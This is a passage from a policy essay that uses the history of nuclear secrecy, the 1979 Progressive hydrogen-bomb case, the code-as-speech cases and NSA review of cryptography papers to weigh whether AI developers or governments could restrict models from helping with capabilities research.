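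To get that effect, the companies would need common rules about which work to restrict, because targeted developers would quickly find the company with the loosest classifier. To delay those developers by more than a few months, they would also need the makers of open-weight models to join, including several in China. Those makers would have to agree before releasing their next models, since nobody can take back weights that have already been downloaded.

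## Nuclear secrecy: information classified from the start

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade rival laboratories in several countries to keep dangerous results to themselves. They knew that a single laboratory could make everyone else's silence pointless by publishing. AI companies that wanted to withhold help together would face the same problem. The physicists' effort failed, but by 1946 the United States had a law that made almost everything about nuclear weapons secret by default.

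### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Neutrons are particles found in most atomic nuclei. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike other atoms, and the energy released would grow very quickly. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists found scientific secrecy alien and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

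The proposal became urgent in January 1939, when news spread that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on this question secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

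On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter itself, he wrote more tentatively that such a step might be necessary, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about fission research but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed with no cable, and the French team published its evidence that fission does release neutrons.

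The Columbia group had found the same thing, but nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. Fermi agreed to delay the group's papers because most of his colleagues wanted to. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date to protect credit for discoveries but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted the plan would work.

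Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared that his team would lose credit and funding if others published first. The French also thought, wrongly, that the secret was already out. An American press release had said that a Washington group saw neutrons coming from uranium, but those neutrons were a harmless side effect. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon warned their governments.

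According to Weart, only Columbia and Paris were doing this kind of experiment at the time. Even with so few laboratories, a vague letter and a misleading press release were enough to make the agreement fail. A similar agreement in AI would have to include many more developers, most of which have investors to satisfy.

The physicists had more success in 1940, after war had broken out. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded others to do the same. He recognised that withholding work was a sacrifice for young physicists without a reputation, and proposed paying them extra. When he asked the government's uranium committee to organise censorship, an admiral suggested that the scientists do it themselves.

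Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review of fission papers through the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. He wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any doubtful paper on fission. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, Breit usually circulated the paper to a small subcommittee, which considered whether it should be published, and then told the editor the result. The arrangement was voluntary and was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit.

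Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. France was falling to the German army, so the danger no longer seemed remote. Breit also needed agreement only from American scientists and editors, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal, the *Physical Review*. Even so, in June 1940 a paper from Berkeley described the first step towards making plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. The researchers had not seen any connection with weapons. A system that relies on researchers to flag their own dangerous work will miss any danger they don't recognise.

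### What the silence achieved

The withheld result that most plausibly changed history concerned graphite, a form of carbon. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In spring 1940, measurements by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed after a senior colleague also asked.

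In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe obtained a much higher figure. Germany abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that it never got enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) attributes the decision to Bothe's error, and Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated German wartime reports and repeated Bothe's experiment in a computer simulation. Bothe had measured the graphite's neutron absorption at 9.2 millibarns, but his calculation used a wrong value for another property of carbon, as did Fermi's. Correcting that value lowers Bothe's result to 7.7, still well above the 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. The remaining difference was real, because German graphite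 contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurities, but it judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany didn't have enough coke, the usual raw material for graphite, even to make steel. The Americans had found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and could order the largest manufacturer to give their project priority.

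The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the figure that Fermi kept secret, 3.0 millibarns, in 1939. Park and colleagues think that Fermi reached it largely through errors in the experiment. Publication might still have helped Germany a little, since an American measurement that agreed with Heisenberg's prediction could have made Bothe suspect impurities sooner. But Germany would still have needed to obtain pure graphite.

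The absence of published research also revealed information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's biography of him. Flerov had a personal reason to notice the gap. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, an important paper that he and Konstantin Petrzhak published in the *Physical Review* in 1940 had vanished from public discussion.

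Even the general public could see signs of the secrecy. *Time* reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. This is a case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but its effect is hard to measure, because spies would probably have alerted Moscow even if the journals had looked normal. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports from the West, according to the archive's introduction to a declassified letter from Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head.

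### How information becomes Restricted Data

Voluntary censorship left the final decision with authors and editors. In spring 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* asked Richard Tolman, an adviser to the bomb project, whether to print some plutonium papers that their authors had held back during the war. Tolman answered that such an article was "the property of the author", and that neither the author nor the editor had any legal obligation to consult anyone (APS News, 2024).

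That changed on August 1, 1946, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* calls it the first US statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The Act created a category called Restricted Data and gave control of it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. A second Atomic Energy Act replaced it in 1954, allowing private nuclear power but keeping the category. The current definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

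Ordinarily, a document becomes secret when an official judges that releasing it would harm national security and marks it secret. Restricted Data needs no such decision because the law has already classified the whole subject. Suppose an engineer at a private company works out a new way to enrich uranium, using only textbooks. The method concerns the production of special nuclear material, so it falls within the definition of Restricted Data. Unless the government has already declassified that information, it is secret as soon as the engineer writes it down, even if no official knows it exists. Sharing it can be a crime if the engineer intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe that the disclosure would, and the government can ask a court to forbid the disclosure.

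Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Congress may not have intended the law to cover so much. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein writes that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret no matter who produces it (quoted in Physics World's review). The government relied on that interpretation in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

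A U.S. House committee examined the power the following year, alongside patent secrecy orders and cryptography, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Federation of American Scientists, which calls the policy constitutionally questionable, says it was last used in 2001, when the Energy Department classified parts of an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

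People outside the government also have trouble finding out exactly what is classified. The Energy Department, which took over the Commission's duties, issues detailed classification guides, but it writes them for people inside the nuclear programme. An outsider can understand the general definition and still not know whether a particular result has been declassified.

Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the department can declassify data only if it decides that publication would not create "undue risk to the common defense and security". It must then remove the data from the category. The law also requires it to keep the remaining secrets under continuous review. The "undue risk" standard is useful because it allows officials to release information that carries some danger. But officials may take the blame for a disaster if they release too much, while few people notice excessive secrecy.

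Declassification is also not always complete or final. The 1954 Act created another category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of weapons, and the Energy and Defense Departments share responsibility for it. In some cases the U.S. Code allows officials to return information to the Restricted Data category.

### The Smyth Report

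A year before the first Act, the government chose to disclose part of what it knew about the bomb. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published a history of the bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Truman personally approved the release, according to *Smyth report chemical weapon coverup* (2017). Smyth argued in the preface that citizens needed the information to decide on policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more would face severe penalties. The report gave the public a good deal of information and showed thousands of departing staff exactly how much they could say.

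*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses the report's drafts and related letters to show what the censors removed. They kept the basic nuclear physics and cut the engineering of the weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The Hanford factory complex, which made the plutonium, had used a fifth of the Manhattan Project's resources but got two paragraphs. Groves wanted to exclude work that an ordinary scientist could not repeat without unavailable supplies. Smyth admitted he was unsure how to apply this test, but it makes sense, because hiding what a competent physicist could work out anyway gains little. The censors therefore concentrated on what others would find hardest to reproduce. An AI developer that withholds help only where its model provides large uplift applies much the same test.

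Groves also asked Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt they had not received enough credit might reveal secrets while claiming it.

Even this careful release included a mistake that the government could not undo. The first version contained a sentence about a problem in running reactors, which somebody later cut from the Princeton University Press edition. The Soviet version was presented as a translation of the Princeton text, yet it included the deleted sentence word for word. Someone in Moscow had evidently compared the two American versions, and the deletion would have shown them which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

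### How much time secrecy bought

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test and earlier than almost anyone in Washington had expected. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves once told the Senate the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1948 the CIA put the most likely date in mid-1953. People with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, perhaps because they knew how hard the industrial work had been.

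The Soviets had help from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1944, Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, reported on efforts to learn more about the project (*Letter from Boris Merkulov*). Flerov later estimated that the spies saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Soviet scientists had reason to play down the spies' contribution, and former intelligence officers to exaggerate it. But if these estimates are about right, stopping the leaks would have delayed the Soviet bomb only until 1950 or 1951.

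A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviets more than secrecy did. Groves had quietly secured control of 97% of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin writes that this significantly hampered the Soviet project. The country's ruined heavy industry was another obstacle, but Soviet physicists had begun working out the science midway through the war.

Britain is a useful comparison because its scientists already had much of the knowledge. Many had worked on the American project before the 1946 Act ended most cooperation. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it on October 3, 1952, more than three years after the first Soviet test. The comparison is rough because Britain had fewer resources and started later, but even with that knowledge, it needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium.

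In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tested how well secrecy protected the design of a nuclear bomb. In its Nth Country Experiment, young physicists with recent doctorates tried to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in spring 1964, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could communicate with their supervisors about the design only in writing, to prevent unintended hints. Dobson and Selden finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and it underwent a "hypothetical test" the following April. They later learned that their bomb would have worked, with an explosive force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving declassified reports.

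The result was evidence against the belief that the bomb depended on a single secret, though the experiment was easier than a real weapons programme. The physicists were among the best young researchers in the country, had access to the laboratory's computers, and knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not. They also only had to design the weapon on paper. In their report, they estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees.

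The physicists had used only public sources, but their design was Restricted Data from the moment they produced it. When the Energy Department released the reports decades later, it removed the list of published works they had read. This made some sense, because a list of the useful sources would save the next team a lot of searching. According to the National Security Archive, however, access to nuclear material is still the biggest barrier to building a bomb. Gordin adds that no country since has built one faster than the United States did during the war, although far more information is now public.

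### What carries over to AI

The graphite case, the uranium shortage and the Nth Country Experiment all suggest that hiding ideas delayed other countries by a year or two at best, and that shortages of materials and industrial capacity delayed them longer. Withholding an AI model's help may have a larger effect than hiding ideas did. James Frank, the Livermore scientist who edited the Nth Country reports, argued that blueprints are much easier to pass on than the understanding needed to use them. A capable model offers some of the practical skill that spies found hard to steal because, unlike a document, it can look at a failed experiment and suggest what to change.

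The American government could enforce nuclear secrecy partly because it owned the project and employed most of the people who understood it. It could require security clearances, divide up the work and post guards. Private companies in several countries hold the equivalent knowledge about AI. A version of the Atomic Energy Act for AI could bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would have little power over Moonshot in China. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are closer to nuclear secrecy than its restriction on Fable 5 is, but no law required them.

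Nuclear secrecy also affected relatively few people, because hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories and, after 1954, the nuclear power industry needed the information for their work. A law that classified all data about training AI models would cover university courses, hospital research and Jonathon Ready's travel app. The law could be limited to the largest training runs, but many of the methods used in those also work in smaller ones.

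Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. A frontier model requires thousands of them, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. A few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Controlling chips also doesn't require reading people's requests and guessing their purpose.

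Chips are still a weaker bottleneck than bomb-grade material, which has very few legitimate buyers. Every large technology company wants chips, and a developer that can't import them may be able to rent time on them in another country. Better training methods also get more out of each chip, so the number needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The scarcity may not last, either. Most people thought uranium was rare before the war, but governments found plenty once they started searching. China is trying to produce its own advanced chips. Moonshot is only about three months behind despite years of export controls, although it might have been closer without them.

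Plutonium and chips also limit progress in different ways. A country with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb has no bomb. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a developer with half as many chips and the same researchers would still progress about 73% as fast. Restricting chips could therefore slow a developer noticeably, but would probably not stop it from eventually reaching the same level.

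## Court orders against publication: the Progressive case and after

In 1979, the US government sued *The Progressive* to obtain a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow such orders, and a government that ordered an AI company to stop its model from helping with research might have to satisfy the same rules.

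### The rule against prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". A court order that blocks publication, known as a prior restraint, keeps the material from the public, usually because of a prediction that outsiders can't check. Punishing a publisher after publication also burdens speech, but by then people have seen the material and can judge whether the government's fears were reasonable.

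The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on court orders against publication in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges permanently ban newspapers they found "malicious, scandalous and defamatory", and officials had used it against a Minneapolis paper. The Court struck the law down five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes left room for a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of soldiers. The harm from printing such details would be specific and almost immediate.

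Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to use the exception. After the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, the government asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such an order.

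The six justices did not agree on what would have met that burden. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. Either test requires the government to show much more than an increased risk. When the law professor Alexander Bickel, who represented the *Times*, had to say during the case whether any prior restraint could be justified, he gave the hydrogen bomb as the point where one could be.

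### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy around the production of American nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public sources, visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed employees, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the editors hoped explaining the weapons would help the public debate them.

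The government learned of the article because the editors wanted people to check it. A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to publish. When the editors dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department a final version for comment. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and on March 8, 1979, the department asked for a court order. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary one the next day, saying he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

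The government treated the article as secret from birth, so it did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Goodale (1979) explained this in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column published while the case was before Warren. The government also argued that it could censor facts from public sources if someone combined them into something dangerous.

The magazine replied that the material was already public. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, swore for the government that the public literature did not contain the article's main concepts. Warren ruled on written statements alone, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. Part of the case took place in closed session. Morland and the editors had refused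 security clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could publish, so their lawyers could not tell them what the government had said in that session.

### Warren's reasoning

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he worried that it might let a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". People who want AI models to withhold help with capabilities research also worry about speed. The judge noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. He also recalled that French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary point, and that nobody noticed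 for about a year.

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment from publishing them, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them. He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, which put it within the *Near* exception, and found that it also met Stewart's test.

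That last finding is hard to defend. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get the weapon, or get it sooner. Foreign engineers would have needed years of work to turn the article into a bomb. The harm might have been irreparable, but it was not direct or immediate like an attack on a troop ship.

Warren relied most heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but someone could later correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning has no obvious limit. If a judge considers annihilation a billion times worse than wrongly censoring one article, censorship is justified whenever it removes more than a one-in-a-billion chance of annihilation, and almost any physics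 paper might qualify. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone could make the same argument against almost any paper on training methods. To limit the argument, a court would have to require good evidence that the danger is likely, as Stewart's test does but Warren's comparison of errors does not.

Warren was reluctant to restrain publication. As far as he knew, no American court had ever done so in this way. He offered both sides a last chance to settle through a panel of five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. The federation had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could one day cause the same conflict. Mediation did not resolve the dispute, and the injunction took effect in late March.

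Much of the press wanted the magazine to back down. The *Washington Post* called the case "a real First Amendment loser" and told *The Progressive* to forget about publishing. Editors feared that higher courts would agree with Warren and leave every newspaper with less protection.

### How the secret came out

The injunction lasted six months, during which the government's own lawsuit drew attention to the material. Before the suit, few readers could have judged whether an economics graduate had got the physics right. The government's decision to sue, and its sworn statements about how dangerous the article was, all but confirmed that he had. A group of scientists at Argonne complained about this in an April letter to Senator John Glenn. The Energy Department classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in full in June despite a court order.

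Meanwhile Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, had found a government report from the 1950s on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. It contained detailed information on hydrogen bomb design. The magazine's lawyers argued that this report and a similar one put the article's contents in the public domain. The government answered that it had declassified both by mistake. In June Warren ruled that the mistake did not make the reports public, and he kept the injunction in place.

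Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, made the injunction pointless. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, which would be won by the first person whose design the Energy Department classified. In late August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing how much he had worked out from public sources, and sent copies to several newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*. But on September 16 another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it.

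The government then dropped its cases against the magazine and the student newspaper because it could no longer protect the secret. The Seventh Circuit appeals court's order of October 1, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of the single word "Dismissed". Morland's article appeared in the November issue, and the following year the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone.

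As with the French physicists in 1939, one publisher who did not cooperate was enough to make everyone else's silence ineffective. The predicted spread of hydrogen bombs has not happened, and historians dispute whether any other country has built one since 1979. This suggests that secrecy was not what kept other countries from building them, though it doesn't prove the article was harmless, because most countries lack the industry to use it or a reason to try.

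### What the case left undecided

No appeals court ruled on the merits, so the case settled very little. Other judges can cite Warren's opinion but are not bound by it. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for rulings on classification. Congress held hearings in both houses but left the born-secret rule unchanged.

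It is therefore still unclear whether the government can forbid private citizens to publish what they have worked out for themselves. No higher court decided how likely, or how soon, a catastrophe must be before a judge may prevent publication. During the appeal, the government also argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect technical data at all. If a court accepted that, the government could restrict a paper on training AI models far more easily than a political pamphlet. The question came up again in the 1990s in disputes about software.

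### Is computer code speech?

At the time, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence even to post the code online. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

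In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge agreed that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the result two to one. The majority said that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no deadline and no prompt review by a court.

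Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's decision. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing took place. The trial court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed course before the courts reached a final ruling.

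*Junger v. Daley* left a more lasting precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the code freely in a printed book but needed a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mainly functional because a computer can run it. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming, but said the government could still regulate what code does if its interests were strong enough. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules, without deciding whether any rule was unconstitutional.

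The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order was lawful because it was directed at what the program did when someone ran it, not at the ideas it expressed.

The digital rights group EFF, which supported Bernstein's case, credits its lawsuits of the 1990s with helping to establish that "code is speech", and argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. The slogan is accurate, but it suggests more legal protection than code has. The current export rules do at least exempt software that is already widely available, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

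### When withholding could be a prior restraint

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so Anthropic's decision that Fable 5 won't help with certain research is not a prior restraint. The decision may itself be constitutionally protected. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media platform's choices about what to carry are protected when they follow the platform's own editorial standards. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the ruling. If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a state would find it difficult to force a developer to answer questions about pretraining. If officials had threatened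 a developer to obtain a refusal, however, the refusal would raise different constitutional questions, because the government may not use a private company to suppress speech that it could not ban itself.

A direct government order is closer to the *Progressive* case. If Congress required every AI model to refuse questions about distributed training, the ban would apply before the model had answered anyone, and it would depend entirely on the subject. A rule that required a licence for each user would look more like the one Bernstein challenged. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a similar requirement, ordering Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its newest models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

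If a court treated such an order as a prior restraint, the government would have trouble meeting Stewart's test, because help with one training run could lead to a catastrophe only through many people's later decisions. Congress has also passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, and Warren called the presence of a specific statute the most vital difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers. The government would do better to use Warren's argument about the disparity of risk, which requires much less evidence that the danger is near.

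All of this assumes that a model's answers count as speech, and American courts have not settled that.

### The speech status of model output

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months, killed himself. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway refused. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared chatbots with protected media but had not shown how they were alike.

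Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to the First Amendment site of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), and she allowed the company to defend its users' right to receive that output. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that the decision was wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that the parties had settled, so no appeal court will rule on the decision.

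Later cases have also avoided the question or are still in progress. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, claiming that it restricted speech. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and that she disputes this defence.

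People who use AI to express themselves have had more success. A political committee in Montana added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates for its flyers. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that in September 2026 a judge stopped the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the committee, because the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. In that case a person had chosen the message and published it, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the words when its model answers a question.

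Stanger and Schneier (2026) treat that difference as decisive in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. They argue that the First Amendment protects expressive choice, and that words nobody chose are a product for which the maker should be liable, unless a human adopts them. They also accuse AI companies of inconsistency. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued both that the claims against it would restrain protected speech and that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. They find some support in *Moody*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform's owners hand decisions to an AI tool.

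Columbia Journalism Review draws a similar conclusion from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described language models as stitching words together without intending to communicate. That paper was about how the models work, not about law, and a listener's rights do not obviously depend on what the speaker intended.

The opposing view starts with the rights of those listeners. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that model output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide which answers an AI may give. On a September 2026 panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Barthold, by then at the technology trade group NetChoice, argued that people have a right to use a model just as they have a right to use a video camera or read Aristotle, even though neither the camera nor Aristotle has First Amendment rights. The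 developer's own choices, such as how strongly a model should disagree with its user, came only third in this argument. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not.

The argument from listeners is persuasive when a researcher asks a model to explain a training method, because an order against answering would keep an idea from someone who wants to learn it, as the injunction against Morland's article did. The argument is weaker for an agent that logs into a company's cluster, changes a setting and restarts a training job, because people may never read the commands it types. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the panel that how the First Amendment applies to agents' actions in the world is an open question. Stanger and Schneier are more certain about agents that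 break into other companies' networks, which they do not consider speech.

Courts may therefore protect ideas about AI research much more than the work of carrying it out. A government that wanted to slow capabilities research would have a better chance in court if it restricted only the work that AI agents do, and not explanations or published code. Such an order would still cover much of the help that AI developers now get from their models.

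## Review before publication: the NSA and academic cryptographers

While the government was suing *The Progressive*, the National Security Agency (NSA) was looking for a way to see academic cryptographers' papers before publication. The agency reads foreign governments' coded messages and protects the American government's own. Threats, secrecy orders and pressure over research grants had caused an outcry, so in 1981 the NSA asked researchers to submit their papers voluntarily, and many agreed.

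### Why open cryptography worried the NSA

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one of two matching keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the published key to encode a message, but only the private key can decode it. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely, as a shopper and an online shop do today. The private key can also produce a signature that anyone can check with the published key.

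The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method, RSA. It relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. In a toy example, the primes 3 and 11 give the product 33, which the owner publishes along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. The exponent 7 is the secret. It is easy to work out from the two primes, so a product as small as 33 offers no protection, but nobody knew how to factor the product of two primes with a hundred digits each.

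The idea spread quickly. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's former director for Stanford's magazine, reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the RSA report.

In a secret 1981 lecture, since declassified, an NSA instructor explained why public research on codes worried the agency. If first-class American mathematicians studied codes in public, they would probably educate the countries whose messages the NSA was reading, and those countries might switch to better codes. The mathematicians might also publish a way to break an American code, though the lecturer thought this less likely. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that the government kept its coding machines for decades. Some dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so a published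 breakthrough could make them obsolete early.

Hellman thought secrecy was dangerous too. Businesses were starting to link their computers and would need encryption that the government was not going to provide. In a memo to Stanford's lawyer, he argued that weak commercial cryptography was a threat to national security.

### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

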